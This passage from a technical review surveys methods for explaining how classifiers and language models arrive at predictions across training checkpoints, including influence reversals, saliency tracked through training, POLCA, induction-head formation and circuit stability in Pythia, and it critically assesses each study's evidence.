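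While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, giving the dog more weight helped it learn the sparrow's features, since both are animals. When it began to distinguish mammals from birds, the dog's influence on the sparrow became harmful. The network still treated the two animals much alike, so strengthening mammal features for the dog also strengthened them for the sparrow. The dog's influence on the cat stayed helpful for longer and became harmful when the network began to distinguish the dog from the cat. Each harmful influence peaked at about the time the network's internal representations of the two items separated.

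To check this, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared the loss on every other item throughout training instead of only at the end. The differences in loss followed a similar pattern to the Bayesian scores and to a formula they derived for this network. However, the scores in their main comparison used the settings that agreed best with retraining, which partly explains the close match.

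They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the network most on the cat, and removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm. These two points in training matched the extremes of the Bayesian score. For the sparrow, the most important period came earlier, as expected from the hierarchy.

This is good evidence that the scores can identify when an example has its greatest immediate effect. But Lee and colleagues measured the loss only during the 100 epochs when the dog was missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the dog at the peak would have changed the finished network more than removing it at another time.

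The transitions in this work are changes in what the whole model has learned, not changes in the predicted class of a single input, and the small network doesn't predict classes. A transition might well cause class changes, for example if a network labels a sparrow "mammal" until it learns to separate birds from mammals. But an input near a class boundary can also change class through a small fluctuation, without a transition. So even if influence peaks at a transition, it may not peak at a class change.

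The reversals still matter when an analyst adds up influence. Lee and colleagues point out that an example's early help and later harm could cancel in a method such as TracIn, which sums influence over all of training. The dog might then appear unimportant to the sparrow's prediction despite having had a large effect at two stages. This is another reason to add up contributions over an interval around a class change.

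### Tests on language models

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, a small language model, by grouping tokens according to their role in the text. Very early in training, training on opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this influence soon became harmful as the model learned to distinguish them. Another group consisted of tokens in repeated patterns, where a token follows the same token that it followed earlier in the text. The influence between these tokens began to strengthen around step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined.

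Language models predict such repetitions with components called induction heads. To see them form in more detail, Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Only the influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as the heads formed. A direct measure of the heads' activity began to rise slightly earlier, so in this case measuring influence confirmed the transition but gave no early warning of it.

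In the most informative experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with three million parameters and multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four for 500 steps, at a different point in each run. Every run had the same starting parameters and data order. Without the increase, the induction heads formed at around step 7,000. An increase in the earliest periods delayed them or prevented them from forming properly. An increase between steps 2,000 and 2,500 made little difference, and one from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000.

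The Bayesian scores from the unaltered run matched these results. Extra weight was harmful while the scores showed repeated tokens interfering with one another, and helpful once the scores were quickly becoming more favourable. Unlike the removals in the small network, this intervention had effects that outlasted the change itself, so it is better evidence that the timing of data can alter what a model learns later. However, it changed the weight of a whole category of tokens and used a single set of starting weights.

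## Classifiers whose explanations are recomputed at successive checkpoints

Retraining can show which training examples a prediction depends on, but not which parts of the input the network uses. To study the latter, an analyst can compute a saliency map at every checkpoint instead of only at the end. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives a simple example, a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from a list of numbers, one for each prime. After the first epoch, the map of which numbers most affected the class scores was noise. By the fourth, it was smooth, and as training continued, the sensitivity moved towards primes below about 2,000, where the two classes differ most clearly.

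Few studies recompute a classifier's explanations at successive checkpoints. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tracks saliency through the training of reinforcement-learning agents, identifies only two earlier attempts at a systematic, quantitative analysis. Since then, at least three methods have been proposed for using a series of saliency maps to explain how a classifier learned.

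### How a network learns to recognise a 7

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, introduced I2X, short for "Interpretability to Explainability". Their main example is ResNet-50, a standard image network, which they trained on the MNIST digits for two epochs. I2X computes its maps with Grad-CAM. This method weights each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer by how strongly it affects a class score, then adds the maps together. I2X has five steps:

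1. Divide each image into a grid of patches and cluster the patches by the features that the finished network computes for them. This gives 32 recurring patterns, such as a corner or a horizontal stroke.
2. Every 40 training steps, compute a Grad-CAM map for each image. A pattern's intensity in an image is the average saliency of the patches that belong to it.
3. Measure how the network's confidence in each class changed between successive checkpoints, and group the images whose confidences changed in similar ways.
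4. For each group, average the changes in confidence and the increases in intensity. Decreases and very small increases count as zero.
5. Fit a regression that predicts the changes in confidence from the increases in intensity.

The regression coefficients are:

β = (PᵀP + λI)⁻¹ PᵀC

P has one row per group of images and one column per pattern, and C has one row per group and one column per class. The penalty λ keeps the coefficients small. A positive coefficient for a corner and the class "7" means that confidence in "7" tended to rise in the groups where saliency on the corner rose. If there are fewer groups than patterns, the data can't separate the patterns' effects, and the penalty determines how the effect is split among them.

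The network distinguished 7s from 6s and 2s early. A diagonal stroke in the lower centre and a horizontal stroke in the upper centre, both of which 6s lack, separated 7 from 6. A corner at the centre right, which most 7s but only a few 2s have, separated 7 from 2. The digits 1 and 9 took longer because they share several patterns with 7. I2X did not find evidence that separated 7 from 9 until checkpoint T31, or from 1 until T43. The evidence that separated 7 from 1 was the same centre-right corner that had separated 7 from 2 much earlier.

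The order of these events is clearer than their timing, because the label T43 doesn't fit the schedule that Li and colleagues describe. Two epochs of MNIST in batches of 128 take about 940 steps, enough for only 23 checkpoints at 40-step intervals.

When retrained with the data in a different order, the network learned to separate 7 from 2 in a different way, starting from a dot at the upper centre. In both runs, one pattern switched back and forth between supporting "7" and supporting "2". Only the first run had another pattern that supported "7" throughout these switches, and the second run's finished network misread more 7s as 2s. Two runs are too few to show that the unstable pattern caused the extra errors.

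Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the second network for one more epoch on a tenth of the training data, with or without the images that contained the unstable pattern. Leaving those images out reduced the average number of confusions between 2 and 7 on the test set from 14.8 to 9.8. In a similar CIFAR-10 experiment, the suspect pattern was an edge between black and orange, which appears in pictures of both orange cats and orange dogs. Confusions between cats and dogs fell from 261.2 to 238.6, but the standard deviations across runs were 31 and 22, so this difference could well be due to chance.

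The MNIST result is somewhat stronger, but it lacks an important control, which is to remove the same number of randomly chosen images. That might also have helped. Li and colleagues say they assign responsibility for the network's behaviour rather than establish causes, and the regression supports only that weaker claim. Saliency on a pattern and confidence in a class rose together, possibly because the same weight updates produced both.

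I2X would need several changes to explain why the prediction for one photograph changed from "car" to "truck". It computes each map for the network's current prediction, so the map before the change would be for "car" and the map after it for "truck". An analyst would need to map the margin between the two classes at both checkpoints. This seems feasible, since *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces differences between a language model's output scores back to parts of the prompt across fine-tuning checkpoints. The analyst would also need to keep decreases in saliency, because the class may have changed when the network stopped relying on a feature that had favoured "car". Covering the highlighted patch and running both checkpoints again would test whether the prediction depended on it. Even with these changes, I2X would not identify the training images that caused the switch.

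### The two chains of an immune receptor

The same group developed a related method, Explainability From Training (EFT), and applied it to immunology in *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). T cells are immune cells whose receptors recognise short protein fragments called peptides. Each receptor has two chains, alpha and beta. Another cell presents the peptide to the receptor on a carrier called an MHC molecule. The group studied four classifiers that predict whether a given receptor will bind a given peptide. NetTCR-2.2 is a convolutional network, and MixTCRpred, TULIP and TCR-SRIM are transformers.

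EFT gives every amino acid in a set of tracked inputs an importance score between 0 and 1 at each checkpoint. An amino acid's scores over training form its importance trajectory. EFT divides each trajectory by its total, which preserves when the amino acid mattered most but not how much it mattered, and then clusters trajectories with similar shapes. An amino acid is "active" at the checkpoints where its score is in the top fraction of its own history, so every amino acid is active at some point, even if its importance is never more than noise. The dominant clusters are more meaningful, because a cluster is "dominant" at a checkpoint if its active members have the highest average importance and that average exceeds a threshold.

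To check the scores against biology, Li and colleagues assembled 388 structures of receptors bound to peptides, nearly all from X-ray experiments. Some structures contain several copies of the same complex, so the benchmark has 619 samples. The structures show which amino acids are close together when the receptor binds. The hit rate is the share of a model's 25% most important positions that are also among the 25% closest to the other molecule. Random scores would give a hit rate of about 25%.

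The models tended to learn from the alpha chain before the beta chain. The role of the MHC molecule shows most clearly in a comparison of two versions of TULIP. The hit rates for the two chains rose and fell together over training when the input included the MHC type (correlation 0.68), but not when it was left out (0.06). Li and colleagues suggest that a model without the MHC type has to infer it from the sequences, and that it uses one chain as a stand-in and relies less on the other.

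They describe this as a conflict between the chains, but a correlation near zero means the hit rates were unrelated, not that one rose as the other fell. They did see importance shift in opposite directions on the two chains early in training, between epochs 0 and 18, in a case study of one receptor that recognises cytomegalovirus, a common virus. But they measured TULIP only every six epochs, so this finding rests on about four measurements. The conflict seems to have had little effect on accuracy. TULIP scored about the same with the MHC type as without it, or slightly worse, on every test they report.

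Li and colleagues also conclude that convolutional networks rely more on the peptide and transformers more on the receptor. This is hard to accept because they tested only one convolutional network, and especially because they used a different saliency method for it. Two saliency methods gave different explanations for the same transformer. The explanations were more consistent across random seeds in the two models they checked.

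The cytomegalovirus case is the closest this study comes to tracking an input through training. To explain a class change, the study would need to record the predicted probability of binding alongside the importance scores and use checkpoints much closer together. If the prediction crossed the threshold just as importance moved from one chain to the other, replacing amino acids in each chain could show whether that shift caused the class change.

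### When the important words stop changing

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, examines when during training the evidence behind a text classifier's predictions stabilizes. The method scores each word, or piece of a word, by multiplying its numerical representation by the gradient of the classifier's score for the correct class. It then takes absolute values and divides them by their total, so each text's scores add up to one.

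Explanation drift measures how much the ranking of the words changes from one epoch to the next:

Dₜ = average over texts of [1 − ρ(Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁)]

Here Eₜ is the list of scores for a text after epoch t, and ρ is the rank correlation. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window is at or below a threshold. In the experiments, the window was two epochs and the threshold was the median drift over the whole run.

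Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on two tasks. The tasks were to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and to determine whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run. Accuracy at that epoch was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar interprets this as evidence that explanations stabilize before accuracy does, or at about the same time.

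However, these settings make epoch 3 almost inevitable. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, the median is the average of the middle two, D₃ and D₄. The window starting at epoch 2 has a higher average and fails, so the first to pass is the window starting at epoch 3, whose average equals the median. Drifts of 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37 would give a stabilization point of epoch 3, even though the explanations had barely become more stable. The drift curves are more informative and show a clear early drop. A threshold fixed in advance and a longer run would make the stabilization point meaningful.

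In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added an artificial shortcut by putting a marker word that matched the label at the start of 80% of the training texts, leaving the validation texts unchanged. The share of importance that fell on the marker peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. The largest drop in peak accuracy was from 88.9% to 84.6%, for DistilBERT on QNLI. The marker's share of importance revealed the shortcut, but measuring it requires knowing which word to suspect. The stabilization point was epoch 3 with or without the marker, so it did not indicate whether the shortcut was present. Dhayalkar also suggests that stopping training near this point could make a model more robust to unusual data, but did not test this.

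Drift is poorly suited to explaining a class change because it ignores signs. If a word goes from supporting "positive" to opposing it equally strongly, its absolute score stays the same and the drift is zero, although the prediction may have reversed. An analyst would need to keep the signs, use the margin between the two classes, and follow one text at each training step instead of averaging over 500 texts once per epoch.

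### Errors that recur at every checkpoint

All three methods depend on saliency scores, which can be misleading no matter how many checkpoints they are computed at. Dhayalkar's combination of choices is a particular concern. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that maps made by multiplying the input by the gradient still looked much like the originals after random weights had replaced the learned ones in an image network. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when absolute values were used, but when signs were kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The input is the same in both maps, so a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score whatever the network has learned. If the same is true of words, some of the apparent stability in Dhayalkar's results comes from the text rather than the model.

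Grad-CAM passed those tests, but it can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image network whose design prevented it from using the bottom 24% of each picture. Its Grad-CAM maps still highlighted that area, which accounted for about 22% of the maps' total magnitude. They also proved that this fault occurs, on average, in a simple network with random weights, so it can be present from the first checkpoint. It arises because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even where later layers treat different parts of the image differently. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each position separately, gave the excluded area no importance, but it also blanked out some areas that the network could use.

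This fault probably doesn't affect the I2X results directly. ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions just before its final layer, so every position has the same weight and Grad-CAM's single weight is correct. But each position in the last convolutional layer can depend on a large part of the image, so a highlighted corner doesn't prove that the network used only the pixels in that corner.

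If an explanation method always exaggerates the importance of the same bright patch by the same amount, subtracting one checkpoint's map from the next removes the error. The error still makes stability measures such as explanation drift less accurate, because it makes the maps look more alike. Errors can also change during training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that ordinary training gave noisy, diffuse maps, while training on deliberately perturbed images gave sparser ones. A map may therefore become sharper between two checkpoints even if the network relies on the same features.

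A series of checkpoints makes some errors easier to catch. If training started from random weights, the first checkpoint serves as a randomisation test, and an analyst should distrust a method whose map there closely resembles the final one. The analyst can also plant a feature and check whether the maps highlight it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on images in which a marker in one corner identified one of the classes. The network was 98% accurate on marked images and 63% accurate on clean ones. On marked images, the peak of the saliency map fell in the marker's corner 96% of the time for a plain gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On clean images, these figures were 56% and 92%. Repeating this test at each checkpoint would show whether the peak moves to the corner at the same time as the network starts to rely on the marker.

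### Regions inside the training images

A saliency map of the tracked input can't show where the network learned to use a feature, and a list of influential training images doesn't show which part of each image mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine the two. They first score each training image z by how closely its loss gradient points in the same direction as that of the test image x:

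S(z, x) = cos(∇ℓ(x, θ̂), ∇ℓ(z, θ̂))

They then calculate how much this score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. The result is a saliency map of the training image that depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlights the person if the test image shows a person, and the dog if it shows a dog.

Their most convincing example is a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows after they added a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the problem. The most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the new map highlighted the square. Grad-CAM doesn't always fail this way. In the textbook's experiment, it usually highlighted the corner even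 when the marker was absent, but an empty corner would be a puzzling explanation without the training image beside it.

Bacha and George also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 pairs of images. In each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of one image, trained the network on it for one more step, and measured the change in loss on the other. The loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This is good evidence that the maps find the pixels that matter for the next step. However, the network had not trained on these images, so the test measures how a region would change the finished network and doesn't show how regions affected it during training.

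*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) had earlier done something similar for text. It used influence functions to estimate how each training example affected the saliency of a particular word, rather than the prediction itself. In one example, a review said the best way to enjoy a film was to lower one's expectations. The model wrongly treated "best" as praise, and the method traced this error to training sentences in which "best" was praise.

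Both methods use only the finished network, and their advantage over an ordinary saliency map comes from including the training data. They could still be valuable at a class change because they connect the feature that changed the prediction to the images or sentences from which the network learned it. An analyst would need to apply them at the step of the change, to the examples in recent batches, and use the gradient of the margin instead of that of the test loss. The analyst would also have to remove the cosine from Bacha and George's score, because the cosine ignores the size of the gradients.

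### Watching an input cross a boundary

Another approach shows where the tracked input lies relative to the classes. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) plotted the boundary between cats and dogs this way. The boundary was almost a straight line in the finished network, but at earlier checkpoints it had regions where the prediction was ambiguous.

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) draws a map for each epoch, with a coloured region for every class. For each checkpoint, it trains a second network to compress the classifier's 512 features into two coordinates and to reconstruct the features from them. It then colours each point on the map by the class that the classifier predicts from the reconstructed features. It locates the boundaries by blending pairs of images from different predicted classes until the classifier scores its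 top two classes almost equally. It also penalises large changes between successive maps, so that a point's movement reflects the classifier's training rather than differences in how each map was drawn.

In one experiment, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were deliberately mislabelled. Within a few epochs, the network predicted the right class for the correctly labelled images. It kept predicting the original class for the mislabelled ones until late in training, which fits the zig-zag paths that Ren, Guo and Sutherland found.

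Another example follows the class change of a single test image. The network was learning to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it. Over three rounds of training, its accuracy on such images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The map shows one image of a cat among ten adversarial images of dogs. As training moved the dog images into the "dog" region, the cat image moved with them, and the network misclassified it.

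This explanation of the cat's class change is plausible and easy to understand at a glance. However, the map shows only that the eleven images moved together, although Yang and colleagues describe the explanation as showing causality. Two coordinates can't preserve all the distances among 512 features, so images that look close on the map may not be close in the network. The maps are also far apart in time, and *NeuroViz* (2026) notes that interactive tools for ordinary networks still rarely show the timing of individual weight updates. Yang and colleagues could test their explanation by repeating the training without the ten dogs, and again without ten adversarial images from elsewhere on the map. If the dogs were responsible, the cat should stay in its own territory only when the dogs are removed.

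## Language models studied through their saved checkpoints

Researchers who study how an image classifier changes during training usually train it themselves. Few could afford to train a large language model, so they rely on developers who publish intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model. Studies of these checkpoints, and of small models that researchers trained themselves, give mixed support to the idea of explaining predictions through training. Some internal structures affect what a model learns in ways that are hard to see in the finished model, while other mechanisms work in much the same way from the time they form.

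### Public checkpoints

Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same public text. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) chose it for *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* because no other family offered checkpoints at so many model sizes. Its early checkpoints were saved at step 0 and at each power of two up to step 512, and each step uses 2.1 million tokens.

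Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so finding a class change between two of them narrows its cause to about 2.1 billion tokens of text. Some newer models have wider gaps, about 4 billion tokens for OLMo-3-7B and about 210 billion for Apertus-8B, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). But the OLMo developers also publish checkpoints from later training, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 3 checkpoints from three successive stages.

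Wide gaps between checkpoints matter most when the model is learning quickly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that the one-billion-weight Pythia model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia has only six checkpoints from that period, which runs from about step 64 to step 2,000.

### The most likely next token as the predicted class

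A language model scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, so the tokens are its classes and the highest-scoring token is its predicted class. Each tracked input is the text up to one position, so a passage of a thousand tokens contains about a thousand tracked inputs. Many of these inputs have several reasonable continuations.

A language model has a class for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers often compare just two tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and measures the margin between the scores for "are" and "is". This margin can cross zero while a third token keeps the highest score, so a crossing doesn't always mean that the predicted class changed.

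A crossing can also have two quite different sources. The last layer of a language model, the readout, has a row of weights for each token. The token's score is the dot product of its row and the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text. If h is the hidden state and d is the row for "are" minus the row for "is", the margin is h · d. Between two checkpoints it changes by:

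Δh · d + h · Δd + Δh · Δd

The first term comes from the change in the earlier layers, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. He and colleagues combined the hidden state from step 1,000 of a Pythia model with the finished model's readout. This combination favoured the correct verb, "are", whereas the readout from step 1,000 had favoured "is", so the hidden state already contained the information needed to choose correctly.

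In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout expressed the information in the hidden states sooner, with little effect on the final loss, though they trained each model only once. If a class change happens early, the top-ranked training examples might therefore have taught the readout how to score "are" and "is" in general, rather than teaching the model about plural subjects. Swapping readouts between the checkpoints on either side of the change would help distinguish these cases without further training.

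*ACLArena* (2026) comes close to recording class changes directly, though over successive stages of later training. It takes a text that one checkpoint generated, runs later checkpoints on the same text, and records at each position whether they still rank the same token first. At most positions, the first checkpoint gave one token nearly all the probability, and later training hardly ever changed the top token. Almost all the changes occurred at the few positions where the first checkpoint had spread the probability more widely. The comparison needs a fixed text because, if each checkpoint generated its own, one changed token would alter the input for every later prediction.

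Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked the loss on a million tokens through five pre-training runs. The loss on many tokens rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. The consistency suggests that these changes depend less on chance in a particular run than do the learning times that Maini and colleagues measured in image classifiers.

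A language model can form a wrong preference early in training and keep it. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model called OPT on 100 million words and tested whether it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 67 categories. Averaged over the 1,000 sentence pairs in each category, the model favoured the grammatical sentences both early and late in training in 34 categories, and the ungrammatical ones at both points in 24. In the other nine, it switched from favouring the ungrammatical sentences to favouring the grammatical ones. Individual pairs may have changed in either direction.

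Manna and colleagues also used two statistical methods to date the main shift in each category. In a run of 30,800 steps, one method dated the shift in the nine categories that improved late to step 20,367 on average, and the other to step 6,994. The point where a margin crosses zero is easier to date than this kind of shift.

### Sudden changes that an average hides

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a smooth curve can be the sum of many sudden drops. Suppose a model learns 100 skills one after another, taking 50 steps for each. The loss on examples that need a given skill drops within 50 steps, while the average loss over all examples falls steadily for 5,000 steps.

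Plotting each example separately solves only part of the problem, because one prediction may need several skills. For example, a model might write the answer to 907 + 526 one digit at a time. To get the tens digit of 1433, it has to add 0 and 2 and also carry a 1 from 7 + 6. The loss on that digit combines the model's progress on both skills.

Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each example's loss curve by direction in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. Their method, POLCA, has three steps:

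1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions along which the slope of the average loss changes fastest. These are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each new one must be at right angles to those already chosen. Discard any direction along which the average loss rises over training, since it probably reflects weights swinging back and forth.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much the weights' movement along that direction changed the example's loss, and add up these changes over training.
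3. For each direction, drop the examples whose loss rose along it, then group the others by the shape of their curves.

For an example x and a direction b, the main part of the estimate in step 2 is:

(b · ∇ℓ(x, θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ))

The first factor is how steeply the example's loss changes along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Without that correction, summing the results over a complete set of directions would give the first-order formula for the whole change in the example's loss. POLCA uses only a few dozen directions out of millions, so it covers just part of the change.

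Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 digits of the answers, measuring them every 20 steps, and checked whether any group consisted mostly of digits that needed a carry. They also looked for "hidden" breakthroughs, meaning sudden changes after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off:

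| What the grouping used | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each digit's loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in each digit's loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by POLCA's directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one group with a high share of carries, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 97% against 51%. The last column needs more caution because the formula for dating a breakthrough, as printed, gives the point where a falling loss levels off, not where the fall begins. A drop that began before step 1,000 could therefore count as hidden.

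Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that fitted a simple grammatical description, such as commas that close a parenthetical phrase. Along one direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them and similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list, had opposite changes in loss. This resembles the opposing groups of images that Rosenfeld and Risteski found. The descriptions are partly a matter of judgement, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels by hand.

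POLCA is the closest counterpart in language models to tracing a single example, because it follows the loss on one token in one text. It shows which other tokens improved through the same movement of the weights, which can suggest what skill the model was learning. Unlike ExPLAIND, it doesn't identify the training examples responsible. An analyst could extend it to do so, because the movement along a direction is a sum of contributions from training examples. The analyst could also track a margin instead of the loss. The estimates would probably be poor on Pythia's later checkpoints, which are 50 times further apart than the measurements in the addition experiment.

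### From training text to single neurons

In toy experiments from 2023, researchers started with the training text and looked for the parts of a model that it had changed. They trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia articles and recorded how much each passage changed each weight, which took 882 gigabytes for one small model. They kept the thousand largest changes from each step, then looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that had strongly changed a given neuron.

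For one neuron in the last layer, these words included "war", "church" and "storm". The researchers switched the neuron off in the finished model. In the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after this change, the prediction changed 56% of the time. In the printed examples, the model began to predict "war" when the neuron was off, so the neuron seems to have been suppressing that word. Calling it a "war" neuron would also exaggerate how specific it was, because the prediction changed in 57% of the cases involving "film", a word that the training record had not linked to the neuron.

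The neuron's activity in the finished model did not stand out on the word "war", which the researchers took as evidence that the training record added information. But their confirming test used only the finished model. The model had about 1,200 neurons of this kind, so switching off each one in turn would have revealed the same effect without the training record. The record does add the link to particular passages.

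The method linked only 23 neurons to particular words, none of them in the early layers. It did not work for attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions in the text. It would also require an enormous amount of storage for large models. The researchers estimated that a complete record for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take 490 exabytes before compression.

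### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known mechanism that researchers have watched form. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", this attention head raises the score of "B" as the next token. It normally depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it, which lets the induction head find the token that came after the earlier "A".

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, early checkpoints predict the next token of a repeated sequence from general token frequencies, while later ones copy it from the earlier occurrence, so the predicted token changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes a 2022 study of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer made this transition after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the transition, using earlier text lowered the models'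 loss by less than 0.15 nats, the usual unit of loss. Afterwards, it lowered loss by about 0.4 nats, whatever the model's size.

Matching dates don't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. The researchers therefore built the first half of the mechanism into the model's design. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Changing when the heads could form provides better evidence about how the ability developed than removing a head from a finished model, which could show only that the finished model needs it. Lee and colleagues' reweighting of repeated patterns also changed when induction heads formed, which provides similar evidence about the training data.

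A model's output can change suddenly even when its components change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. An analyst who looked only for a component that changed abruptly when the predicted token changed would have missed these heads.

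### A structure that looks unimportant at the end

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They found that the importance of this structure was easier to see during training than afterwards. Among finished models trained from different random seeds, those with more of the structure did not tend to perform better, so someone looking only at finished models might mistake it for a side effect of training.

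The checkpoints suggested otherwise. The structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the model's accuracy on difficult grammar improved just afterwards. To test whether the structure mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention to grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

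| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar accuracy | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The third row shows that preventing the structure harmed the model's grammar. But the penalty was still in force when its grammar was measured, so this row can't show whether the model needed the structure while learning or only at the end.

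Chen and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing the penalty at different times. When they removed it early, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. When they kept it for much longer, the usual jump never came, even after they removed the penalty. The worst time to remove it was around step 6,000, while the model was adopting an alternative strategy. All of these models ended up training on the same loss, so the lasting differences between them came from their earlier training. However, the benefit of a brief penalty was no longer significant after longer training.

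In *Misleading Endpoints*, Chen concludes more generally that measuring a model only at the end of training can misrepresent what it learned. In this case, though, the finished model had given conflicting evidence. Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from it did more harm than removing others. Chen and colleagues reply that a model may fail to recover from losing a part it doesn't truly rely on. Checkpoints alone would not have settled the matter either, since they showed only that the structure came before the ability. As with induction heads, the causal evidence came from changing the training.

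### Changing parts, stable algorithm

Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence here for studying the finished model. They traced Pythia's circuits for four simple tasks through training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

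The heads in these circuits changed during training, but performance on the tasks stayed about the same. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. On another task, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "11" to "12", lost its role to another head late in training.

To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model solved the name task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. They then measured how much each group contributed at earlier checkpoints. The last group accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and the other groups generally for more than half, with no dramatic shifts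 once the circuit had formed.

Suppose the prediction for this sentence last changed to "Mary" at 10 billion tokens. A history that named the head doing the copying at that point would be out of date by the time training reached 30 billion tokens. A description of the algorithm would still be accurate, but an analyst could have obtained it from the finished model alone.

The result doesn't conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiments, which concern how a structure forms, because Tigges and colleagues measured the algorithm only after every type of component in it had appeared. They also built their measures from the finished circuit, so they could have missed a different method that handled part of the task at an earlier checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that researchers typically work this way, first analysing a completed mechanism and then looking for it in earlier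 checkpoints. Much of what they learn from checkpoints therefore depends on an explanation of the final model.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might show less stability. They also averaged over sets of similar prompts (70 for the name task). The prediction on a single prompt with a margin near zero could depend much more on which heads were active.

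### Answers that reverse under pressure

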